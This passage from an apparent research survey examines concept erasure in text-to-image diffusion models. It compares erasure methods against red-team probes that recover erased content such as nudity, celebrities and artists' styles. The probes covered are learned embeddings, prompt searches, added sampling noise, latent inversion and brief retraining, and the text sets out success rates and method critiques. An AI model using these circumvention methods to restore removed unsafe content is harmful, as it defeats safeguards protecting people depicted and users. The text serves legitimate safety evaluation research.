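| Target, all versions | 25.3 | 9.9 | 24.7 | 8.1 |
| Members of an erased category | 29.5 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Objects to keep | 31.2 | 21.4 | 31.3 | 30.0 |
| Target still there with its attribute | 80.4 | 35.2 | 72.0 | 41.4 |
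| Attribute on the wrong object | 82.2 | 42.4 | 72.0 | 38.3 |

The WordNet step accounts for nearly all the improvement in erasure. Members of an erased category appeared in 10% of images, compared with more than 80% for the six methods that Saha and colleagues tested. The rate was 1.6% for animals but 25% for indoor objects and 19% for kitchen objects, where compound names are common and the rule for handling them is conservative. Attributes ended up on the wrong object in 38% of images, close to the unedited model's 35%.

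HGSS does less well when the prompt also names a second object. The target still appeared with its attribute in 41% of those images, compared with 24% for RECE, and HGSS kept only 30% of the objects that should have survived. Dai and colleagues say this figure isn't comparable with the 53% to 67% for the other methods because they built the set of objects differently. But it is still low. The WordNet step lowered it, and the attention step then restored most of the loss. HGSS kept far more of the other objects on UnlearnCanvas, where the prompts are simpler.

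HGSS takes its categories from WordNet, so its success with them is weak evidence about the image model's weights. Edits that use only the word "mammal", without a list from WordNet, fail, which suggests that the model does not group its animal concepts under that word.

### Can an entity be cut out on its own?

Erasing a concept might unavoidably damage neighbouring ones if the model uses the same internal activity for several concepts. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations that prompts for each concept produced in one cross-attention layer, and treated each concept's activations as a region of space. They estimated $\kappa$, the share of the target concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts, to be 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

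Under certain assumptions, they proved that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. The edit moves the activations for other concepts by at most $\gamma$ on average, and $L$ measures how quickly the picture can change as the activations change. If erasure is perfect, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and a target with twice the overlap forces at least twice the disturbance.

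None of the 13 tested methods both erased the target thoroughly and preserved neighbouring concepts. STEREO left the target in only 3.5% of images from indirect prompts, such as one describing a jockey at a racetrack when the target was a horse, but it scored 18 out of 100 for preserving neighbouring concepts. SEOT scored 85 on preservation but left the target in 24.5% of those images. STEREO's preservation score fell from 32 for castles to 2 for dogs, as the theory predicts.

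The theorem doesn't show that images get worse, because $\gamma$ measures changes in activations, and a donkey's activations could shift without making the donkey look worse. Overlap also cannot explain all the damage, since castles overlap little with other concepts and their neighbours still did badly. The choice of neighbours inflates the estimates too. Mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap for horses, but a mare is a horse, so erasing horses should erase mares, and some of this "damage" would count as success by SEE's standard.

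Better text encoders may not prevent damage to neighbouring concepts. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between their five target concepts and other concepts in FLUX's T5 text encoder, but erasure on FLUX still damaged neighbouring concepts more than others. The concepts may therefore become entangled in the network that generates the image.

Some methods can reduce the damage. *HOSE* allows only changes orthogonal to the text vectors of protected concepts, and it preserves image quality better than competing methods, though not perfectly. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), an edit removed its target completely, and a classifier still recognised closely related concepts in 78% of images on average.

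An entity seems easier to separate from its attributes than from its neighbours. A model that no longer draws the couch can still draw blue, so it did not store the colour only as part of the couch. The edit disturbs the link between the colour and its object, which the model has to work out for each prompt. HGSS can largely restore that link for the remaining object by adjusting the text vectors during generation.

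There is less evidence on relations. SEE tests sizes, colours and materials but no relations, and Komaei Koma and colleagues tested spatial relations only after erasing nudity, which is not an entity. A direct test would be to erase dogs and then ask for a cat chasing a man. If the model could draw the chase as well as before, its ability to draw chasing would not have depended on its concept of a dog.

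## Do erased concepts come back under red-team tests?

Red-team tests of concept erasure try to make an edited model generate the erased concept. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used textual inversion to learn new word embeddings for erased concepts. They first tested five erasure methods, and the embeddings brought concepts back from all five without changing the edited models' weights. The published version covers seven methods, five that change the weights and two that change only the sampling. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods were probably filtering inputs, so a model ignored certain words but could still generate what they had stood for.

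Other researchers soon built programs that search for ordinary text instead of new embeddings. Prompting4Debugging, by Chin and colleagues, looks for problematic prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Tsai and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell to question how reliable concept removal is. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk and found that models edited for safety could still easily produce unsafe images. Later studies probed models without altering the prompt. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) used latent inversion, and *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) used brief retraining.

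Because a single probe tests only one route to an erased concept, Lu and colleagues applied several to the same edited models in an audit presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They erased ten objects, including churches, parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They tested seven erasure methods: gradient ascent, task vectors, UCE, RECE, STEREO and the two versions of ESD. The tests used more than 100,000 images.

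### Steering away from a concept or making it unlikely

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether an edit only stops the prompt from steering the model towards the concept, which they call guidance-based avoidance, or makes the concept less likely whatever the prompt, which they call destruction-based removal. They had introduced this distinction in a workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*

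The difference is easier to see in terms of probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model generates an image $x$ for a prompt $c$ is

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the image without any prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ measures how well the prompt fits the image. Avoidance changes $p(c \mid x)$ for the target's name. Destruction lowers $p(x)$ for every image of the target.

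Suppose that one in 10,000 unprompted images shows a church, and that the word "church" multiplies the odds by a million. The odds become 100 to 1, so 99% of images prompted with the word show a church. If an edit cancels the effect of the word, churches fall back to one image in 10,000, which looks like perfect erasure. But any other input that still multiplies the odds by a million brings them back in 99% of images. If an edit instead makes churches a billion times less likely to begin with, the same input produces a church in one of ten million images. A weaker edit of this kind, which makes churches only a thousand times less likely, still lets that input produce them in 9% of images.

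ESD's training formula fits avoidance because it changes the model's prediction for the target prompt, using the prediction without a prompt as a fixed reference. Gradient ascent fits destruction better because it makes the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the target.

The images generated as the edits grew stronger support this division. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the target gradually degraded and turned into something similar. With ESD, the images changed abruptly and became more varied, like those a model generates without a prompt. This evidence comes only from finished images, whereas a probe based on a sparse autoencoder would examine the features inside the network.

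Red-team results should differ depending on whether an edit destroys a concept or only makes the model avoid it. If the model only avoids the concept, other inputs should bring it back easily, and the edit should do little damage elsewhere. A destroyed concept should be hard to recover, but the edit will probably also damage concepts that share features with it.

### New embeddings and new prompts

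The table shows how often, in percent, the classifier's first guess was the target. "Learned embedding" is textual inversion and "searched prompt" is UnlearnDiffAtk. In the two columns for half-finished images, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised concepts that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

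| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Searched prompt | Half-finished, 5 steps | Half-finished, 10 steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
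| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With plain prompts, all seven methods seem to work, and the target appears in less than 5% of images. But learned embeddings brought UCE's targets back in 71.2% of images, and by CLIP score those images matched their targets about as well as images from the unedited model. For STEREO, the share of images showing the target rose only from 0.0% to 6.3%, and for gradient ascent it did not rise.

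STEREO's result makes sense because it trains against embeddings that textual inversion finds. RECE also erases additional vectors that lead to the target, but it calculates them from the cross-attention matrices instead of learning them from images. RECE did well against searched prompts, at 7.2%, but badly against learned embeddings, at 58.2%. One likely reason is that a prompt must consist of existing words, whereas a learned embedding can be any vector, including ones that RECE's repeated edits never reached.

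Learned embeddings brought back about half as many erased concepts with ESD-u as with ESD-x. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so a new embedding may be enough to get around the edit, whereas ESD-u changes the rest of the network, which every input passes through. Lu and colleagues trained both versions for 200 steps, compared with 1,000 in the original ESD work, so longer training might have made either one harder to get around.

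One probe can miss an erased concept that another recovers. After erasure by gradient ascent, textual inversion recovered almost nothing, but a prompt search brought the target concept back in 6.5% of images.

### Supplying part of the picture

In one test, the original model starts an image and the edited model finishes it. After ten steps, the image is still mostly noise but already contains some of the layout. Models edited with UCE turned these partial images into recognisable images of the erased concept 62.1% of the time.

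An edited model that completes the target from the original model's early denoising steps must itself contribute something about the target. Those steps do much to determine what a picture will contain, but they are not enough for any competent model to finish the target. The model edited by gradient ascent produced it from the same kind of beginning in only 3.2% of images. General damage cannot explain so low a rate, because the classifier still recognised other concepts in 52.2% of that model's images.

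STEREO scored 52.8% on preserving other concepts, about the same as gradient ascent, but its targets returned in 21.2% of images after a ten-step start and 3.2% after a five-step start. It seems to block most of the routes from text to the target but leave the model some ability to draw the target once its outline is there.

Inpainting gives the model much more of the image to work from. Lu and colleagues took images of the target, covered a square in the middle and asked each model to fill it in. The classifier then recognised the target in 77.7% of images from the unedited model and in 61.7% to 69.1% of images from the edited ones. The lowest figure was for gradient ascent, which had resisted the other probes.

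These percentages are weak evidence of what the edited models can draw. The square measures 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, so it covers only 19% of the area, and the classifier also receives the other 81%. A garbage truck with a strange patch in its side is still easy to recognise. Filling the square with something unrelated and running the classifier again would show how much the visible part contributes.

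The CLIP scores are more informative because Lu and colleagues calculated them only for the square.

| Method | Plain prompt, whole image | Inpainting, square only |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 29.5 |
| UCE | 22.4 | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| RECE | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| Task vectors | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 20.9 | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 19.6 | 22.7 |

All the edited models filled the square less convincingly than the unedited one, so the edits had some effect. The scores for UCE, ESD-x and RECE rose most compared with their scores for plain prompts. Task vectors scored 25.9, which supports Lu and colleagues' observation that this method still fills in recognisable targets, though it resists searched text. But a score for a small square is not fully comparable with one for a whole image, and a model can raise its score somewhat by continuing the colours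 and textures around the edge.

### Changing the path from noise to image

An erased concept can also come back when the prompt uses its ordinary name. Many programs generate images with a deterministic sampler, which adds no randomness after the starting noise. Lu and colleagues added extra noise at every denoising step so that the model could reach parts of the image space it would otherwise miss. This method requires no training and no search for new words.

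For the published version, Lu and colleagues also added a probe that uses a small classifier. The classifier estimates whether the unfinished latent is heading towards the target, and the program then nudges the latent in the direction that raises the estimate. The table shows their figures for how often the target appeared, in percent.

| Method | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
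| UCE | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| ESD-x | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
| RECE | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Task vectors | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Lu and colleagues considered textual inversion the strongest test before they added classifier guidance with extra noise, which recovered more targets for every method in the table except RECE. The difference is largest for task vectors, where the recovery rate rose from 6.2% to 35.1%. Task vectors were designed to work regardless of the prompt's wording, and they do resist new wording well, but a test that changes only the wording overstates how much they erase.

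Part of the success of these probes comes from repeated attempts. For each prompt, the noise probe generated 24 images with different amounts of noise and kept the one with the highest CLIP score. If a target appeared at random in just 1% of images, at least one image in a batch of 24 would show it 21% of the time:

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 0.21$$

That is close to UCE's 21.9%. The calculation treats images as independent, which real ones are not, since an edit may fail often on one object and never on another. It still shows that a rate for the best of 24 images cannot be compared directly with a rate for single images. Choosing images by CLIP score also inflates that score. The images chosen for UCE scored 30.7, as high as those made after textual inversion, although the classifier recognised the target less than a third as often as it did after textual inversion.

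The difference is smaller when the comparison is with ordinary random samplers. One that adds a standard amount of noise at each step produced the target in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. Extra noise raised these figures to 27.7%, 30.7% and 21.9%. The increase for ESD-u seems too large to be chance, but some of it may be due to extra attempts unless both samplers had 24 per prompt. Either way, a developer who checks an edited model with one sampler learns little about what users will see with another.

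The noise probe also recovered some concepts that the searches did not. In one example from Lu and colleagues, adding extra noise brought back an erased church in models edited with UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, although neither textual inversion nor UnlearnDiffAtk had recovered it.

Gradient ascent stayed at or below 6.5% in every test except inpainting, where the visible part of the picture distorts the result. This method comes closest to destroying the concept, while UCE and ESD-x fit avoidance best. Task vectors, RECE and STEREO fall in between, because each resists some probes much better than others. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

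### Do styles and objects return equally often?

We can't answer this question from Lu and colleagues' averages. They say they excluded the three artists' styles from their classification results and judged them by CLIP similarity instead, so the percentages cover only the ten objects. Their average CLIP scores combine styles and objects.

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compare a style with an object, though only one of each. They erased churches and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back with three programs that search for prompts. All the test prompts had produced the target in the unedited model, so both concepts start from 100%. The table shows how often, in percent, each search brought back Van Gogh's style (first) and churches (second).

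| Method | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 84 / 100 | 52 / 96 | 64 / 90 |
| SPM | 96 / 96 | 88 / 94 | 90 / 92 |
| AGE | 90 / 66 | 72 / 62 | 76 / 38 |
| RECE | 84 / 62 | 52 / 54 | 40 / 42 |
| ESD | 62 / 70 | 36 / 60 | 42 / 58 |
| Receler | 62 / 56 | 36 / 50 | 38 / 36 |
| AdvUnlearn | 58 / 62 | 38 / 58 | 30 / 30 |
| STEREO | 48 / 42 | 30 / 28 | 24 / 18 |
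| AEGIS | 36 / 28 | 12 / 6 | 10 / 8 |

Overall, neither Van Gogh's style nor churches return more easily after erasure. Averaged over the nine erasure methods, Prompting4Debugging recovered Van Gogh's style slightly more often (69% against 65%), UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches more often (56% against 46%), and Ring-A-Bell recovered both 46% of the time. Individual methods differ more. ESD and Forget-Me-Not protected Van Gogh's style better than churches under all three tests, while AGE protected churches better. The same was true when Li and colleagues repeated the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

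A gap of ten points in this table could easily be due to chance, since each figure apparently comes from about 50 prompts. Some of the Van Gogh figures may also contain copying errors, because suspiciously many methods have identical results under both Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk. RECE matches Forget-Me-Not, Receler matches ESD, and AGE matches Concept Ablation.

Van Gogh's style was the easiest for several methods to erase in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, so other styles, such as Warhol's, might return more often under red-team tests.

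Red-team tests for relations would also need the role-swap check, because an embedding learned from pictures of dogs chasing men would probably encode the dogs and the men as well as the chasing.

### What does robustness cost?

In Lu and colleagues' audit, the methods that best resisted textual inversion also did the most damage to other concepts. With UCE, 75.0% of the images of other concepts stayed recognisable, but textual inversion recovered the erased concept in 71.2% of attempts. The figures were 52.8% and 6.3% with STEREO, and 52.2% and 0.6% with gradient ascent. When used to erase Van Gogh, STEREO and gradient ascent also interfered most with pictures of churches and imitations of Picasso.

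Among these seven methods, some improvement in robustness seems possible with little harm to other concepts, but further improvement seems to do much more. Going from UCE to ESD-u cuts the recovery rate by 39 points and lowers performance on other concepts by fewer than five. Going from ESD-u to STEREO cuts the recovery rate by another 26 points but lowers performance on other concepts by 18.

Other measurements show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues used FID, a distance between the statistics of generated images and real ones, where lower is better. The unedited model scored 16.7. After Scissorhands erased churches, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 6% of the time, but the model's FID rose to 68.0, so it had become much worse at generating images in general. With SPM, the FID was 16.8, but the attack succeeded 94% of the time.

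AEGIS suggests that the trade-off can be improved. Li and colleagues argue that erasing a single word leaves related expressions intact, so they repeatedly search for an embedding near the centre of the concept's expressions and steer the model away from it. To protect everything else, they penalise changes to the weights, but only when this penalty and the erasure pull in opposite directions. After AEGIS erased churches, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded as rarely as it did against Scissorhands, and the FID was 19.1.

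In an experiment on nudity that isolated the effect of the searched embedding, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS in 52.1% of cases without the embedding and 8.5% with it. FID hardly changed, from 17.5 to 17.4. This suggests that improving robustness doesn't always damage other images, but FID measures general image quality and can miss damage to the concepts closest to the target, where erasure usually does the most harm.

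The results also depend on the model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS in 27% of cases for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 16% for churches, compared with 8%, 12% and 6% on version 1.4. Li and colleagues suggest that concepts are more entangled in the newer model, which has a different text encoder and training set. They also say that every method became less robust on Van Gogh and churches, but their figures include exceptions. For example, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn on churches in 44% of cases on version 2.1, down from 58% on version 1.4.

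Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, compared more methods on nudity, which they chose because many different prompts can evoke it. Their method, PPAA, trains the cross-attention layers to move the target concept a limited distance from its original meaning while keeping it close to a general anchor. DUO, which they also tested, learns from preferences between images. The first three columns show how often the erased content appeared, in percent. The last column shows how much the edited model's images for everyday captions differed from the original model's, and lower is better.

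| Method | Before the prompt search | After the prompt search | Learned embedding | Drift in everyday pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26 | 92 | 69 | 13.9 |
| UCE | 41 | 92 | 79 | 4.1 |
| DUO | 2 | 47 | 1 | 6.4 |
| STEREO | 0 | 8 | 4 | 139.5 |
| PPAA | 8 | 83 | 20 | 1.4 |

STEREO was the most robust method overall, but everyday pictures drifted more than 20 times as far with it as with DUO. Chatthee and colleagues write that both methods significantly compromise preservation. The table only weakly supports this for DUO, because everyday pictures drifted less than half as far as with ESD, and DUO resisted both kinds of attack much better. PPAA also did better than ESD and UCE on every measure. Robustness therefore trades off against damage among the best methods at a given time, but the amount of damage that comes with a given level of robustness is not fixed.

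PPAA's results also show why one kind of attack is not enough to test robustness. Learned embeddings succeeded against it only 20% of the time, but the prompt search succeeded 83% of the time. The search took somewhat longer against the more robust methods, averaging about 15 minutes for STEREO and 8 for UCE.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack. After erasure with ESD, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack recovered nudity in 73% of tests by Li and colleagues and 92% of tests by Chatthee and colleagues. After erasure with RECE, it recovered objects in 7.2% of images in Lu and colleagues' audit, but churches in 54% of Li and colleagues' tests. Churches may be unusually easy to recover, but the rate also depends on how long the attack searches and whether a concept counts as recovered when only one of many attempts succeeds. A low rate in a single paper may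 therefore only mean that the attack was weak.

Chatthee and colleagues attribute much of STEREO's damage to its final erasure step, not to its search for embeddings that bring the target back. If they are right, a developer could keep the search and replace the erasure step with a less damaging one. They propose PPAA as the replacement and report that adding STEREO's search can make PPAA more robust.

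## Does bringing a concept back prove that it was never removed?

When a probe makes an edited model draw an erased church, the church may have come from the probe and not from the model's weights. Researchers usually conclude that the model had kept the concept of a church, but this follows only if the church came from the weights. A program that opens a compressed photograph of a church also displays a church, but the information needed to draw it was in the file.

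Bringing a concept back is the weakest evidence that it was never removed when researchers make the probe's input from pictures of the target, because the input may already contain so much of a picture that the model only has to decode it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a learned word embedding has 768 numbers. The starting noise has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384, as many as the finished latent, so it could encode the whole picture.

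### Prompts, embeddings and starting noise

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the same edited models with three kinds of input: text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. Latent inversion finds a starting noise from which the model regenerates a given picture. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, and used an object detector to measure how often the target appeared. The table shows the results in percent. The unedited model scored 96.1% when the prompt named the target.

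| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Noise traced through the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Same noise, prompt names the target | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Noise traced through the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
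| Same noise, prompt names the target | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

With an empty prompt and full access to the edited model, latent inversion reproduced the target more than 92% of the time for all three methods. Weng and colleagues conclude that current erasure methods disrupt the link between text and image instead of fully erasing concepts.

The 92% is poor evidence for that, though it may be true. Receler resists recovery through embeddings much better than the other two methods, yet all three score almost the same on inverted latents. The inverted-latent test may therefore be measuring something that has little to do with the edits, possibly the ability to reproduce whatever picture the researchers traced back.

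### Why an untrained network can pass

Latent inversion relies on a sampler that adds no randomness, so each starting noise always produces the same picture. At each step of generation, the program removes some of the noise that the network predicts. Inversion runs the steps in reverse and adds the predicted noise back. If the predictions during inversion roughly match those made when the picture is generated again, they cancel and the picture returns, whether or not the predictions were accurate.

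An extreme case makes this clear. Suppose a network always predicts that there is no noise at all. Let $z_0$ be the latent of a church picture, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be a number set by the noise schedule, which falls from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. Inversion then does nothing except shrink the latent:

$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\; z_0$$

The "starting noise" is just a faint copy of the picture. Generation scales it back up by the same factor, which restores the church perfectly without any contribution from the network.

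Something similar happens with real networks. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an untrained denoising network with random weights to run inversion on 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift. The table shows the percentage of regenerated pictures in which a classifier recognised the style or the face.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48 | 86 |
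| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA with a noisier starting point | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

TINA, an earlier method by the same researchers, makes inversion more accurate. On the untrained network it produced even more false positives than standard inversion, because more accurate inversion is better at returning any picture from any network.

Weng and colleagues used standard inversion and ran no such control, so their 92% does not show whether the model kept the concept of an airplane or only returned a picture of one. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) has the same problem. It classifies a concept as forgotten only in the short term if inversion reproduces its images, but a network with random weights would also meet that standard for Taylor Swift, even though it never learned the concept.

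Noise traced through the unedited model gives a better test, because the outward and return predictions then come from different networks and need not cancel. An untrained network should therefore fail. UCE still produced the target in 95.2% of images and Receler in 79.0%, which suggests that with an empty prompt both edited models still process the noise much as the original would. This is unsurprising for UCE, which changes only the matrices that process the text. The results for ESD are harder to interpret. Its targets came back 89.9% of the time with noise traced through Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 57.3% with noise from version 1.4, the model that ESD had edited.

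A defence proposed by Weng and colleagues gives a hint of how much of the target comes from the noise. About a fifth of the way through generation, it finds the area where the target is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. With an empty prompt, this reduced how often the target appeared from more than 92% to 35% for ESD, 42% for Receler and 54% for UCE. Much of the target had apparently been in the latent. However, the prompt did not mention an airplane, so even an unedited model might have filled the gap with something else.

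### Is the starting noise plausible?

A stricter test requires a starting noise that the model might plausibly receive in ordinary use. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* applied such a test to nine erasure methods and six targets: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. The researchers traced pictures of each target back to their starting noise and measured how far the likelihood of that noise was from the likelihood of ordinary random noise. They then divided this distance by the corresponding distance for everyday photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the erased target is about as easy to reach as an everyday photograph, and a high ratio suggests successful erasure.

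The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one. The researchers also found that several very different starting noises led to the same picture. They concluded that the methods had not truly erased the concepts.

However, the ratio could make an untrained network look as if it had forgotten nothing. Inversion goes wrong for every picture in such a network, so the distances for churches and for everyday photographs would probably both be large, and their ratio close to 1.

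The researchers themselves asked whether inversion is too powerful. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and ran the shuffled picture through a model edited to erase churches. After they put the squares of the result back in order, its CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, although a classifier's score for "church" had fallen from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The model had reproduced at least some of a shuffled picture that resembled nothing in its training.

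The model did handle the jumble worse than the intact church. On the researchers' scale, where lower means more likely, random noise of this size averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The church led to noise that scored 23,050, and the jumble to noise that scored 23,890, seven standard deviations above the average. This shows that the check can tell a natural picture from a scrambled one, but not that it can tell a concept the model has learned from one it hasn't.

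TINA+ builds a related check into the inversion itself. When a diffusion model adds noise to a latent $z_0$ with $D$ numbers, the squared length of the result should on average be

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

As noise replaces the picture, this value rises towards $D$, which is 16,384 here. In the untrained network, the squared length fell instead, much as it does in the network that always predicts zero. TINA+ therefore penalises any path on which the squared length drops more than ten standard deviations below $m_t$. Near the end of the path, the squared length can fall about 11% below $m_t$ before the penalty applies. TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the path, where inversion is least stable, and uses an empty prompt throughout.

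With these constraints, the false positives on the untrained network disappeared. This is encouraging, but it is not an independent test, because Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty to fix this failure. The penalty also depends only on the length of the latent, so a latent of the right length could still hold an outline of the target.

### What TINA+ recovers

Xiang and colleagues applied TINA+ to models edited with twelve erasure methods, but tested only ESD and STEREO on all four kinds of target. The table shows how often, in percent, TINA+ and the prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk each recovered the target.

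| Target | ESD, prompt search | ESD, TINA+ | STEREO, prompt search | STEREO, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 76.1 | 86.4 | 25.4 | 97.5 |
| Van Gogh's style | 32.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Four objects | 50.5 | 78.0 | 6.0 | 72.5 |
| Three celebrities | 96.7 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 68.0 |

The contrast is greatest for STEREO. It blocked the prompt search almost completely, except for nudity, but it did not block TINA+. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, a model with a newer type of network. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ recovered 42 out of 50.

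Van Gogh's style came back least often, but this does not show that erasure removes styles more thoroughly than objects. Against SPM, which hardly erases Van Gogh, TINA+ succeeded 74% of the time and the prompt search 88%. TINA+ therefore seems to miss the style fairly often even when the model has clearly kept it. This may be because inversion reproduces fine textures such as brushstrokes less accurately than smooth surfaces, as *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* found. Results can also vary a lot within one kind of concept. After STEREO, TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift 94% of the time but Elon Musk only 46%.

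TINA+ may still supply part of what it finds. It recovered churches in at least 90% of cases for seven of the eight methods tested on them, whether the edit was light or destructive. After erasure with Scissorhands, which is highly destructive, the prompt search recovered churches 4% of the time and TINA+ 90%. Either the concept survived an edit that damaged almost everything else, or a damaged model can still rebuild a church when the starting noise contains enough of one.

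Xiang and colleagues also compared the starting noises for four erased objects with the activity those noises caused inside the edited networks. The noises barely grouped by object, but the activity formed clear clusters. They take this as a sign that the concepts survived. But a network that had never learned the word or idea of a tench would probably also respond differently to a fish and a garbage truck.

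### The missing control

An untrained network is a poor control because it lacks everything else as well as the target concept. The proper control is a model with ordinary training that never learned the target. For example, a model trained on every kind of building except churches would still have learned walls, windows and towers, and it might well regenerate a church from an inverted latent. If TINA+ succeeded on that model as often as on the edited ones, its success would not show that the edited models had kept any of the target concept.

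Latent inversion can probably reproduce some images of subjects that a model never learned. People commonly use it to edit photographs of their own pets and relatives, which the model has presumably never seen. It would be of little use for editing faces if it worked only on celebrities.

None of these latent-inversion studies ran the same probe on a matching model trained without the target. Xiang and colleagues came closest with their untrained network, but they tested only Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* used the scrambled church as a comparison, and *M-ErasureBench* has nothing similar. Training a large model twice, once without the target, would be very expensive. A cheaper control would be to run the probe on new photographs of people who are not famous and compare the success rate with that for an erased celebrity. Stable Diffusion 2.0 could not serve as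 a control for nudity because it still produces some, despite its filtered training data.

Learned embeddings raise the same question, since textual inversion was originally a way to teach a model new subjects from a few pictures. In Lu and colleagues' test, however, they almost completely failed to bring back churches after erasure by gradient ascent, even though that model could still draw about half of the other concepts. This means an embedding can't supply a church to just any working model, so when one succeeds, as it usually does with UCE, the edited model has probably contributed a good deal.

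### Concepts that return after harmless training

Some of the best evidence that models retain erased concepts comes from tests that use no pictures of the target. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the edited models on other concepts of the same kind. For erased celebrities, for example, they used pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. They call the return of the target "concept resurgence". The table shows how often the target appeared, in percent, before and after this training. SDD is a method similar to ESD.

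| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
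| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are hard to explain unless the models had kept the faces. A portrait of one actor does not show what another looks like, so when an erased actor's face reappears in response to the actor's name, both the face and its link to the name must have survived in the weights. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 training steps on 250 pictures brought some of them back.

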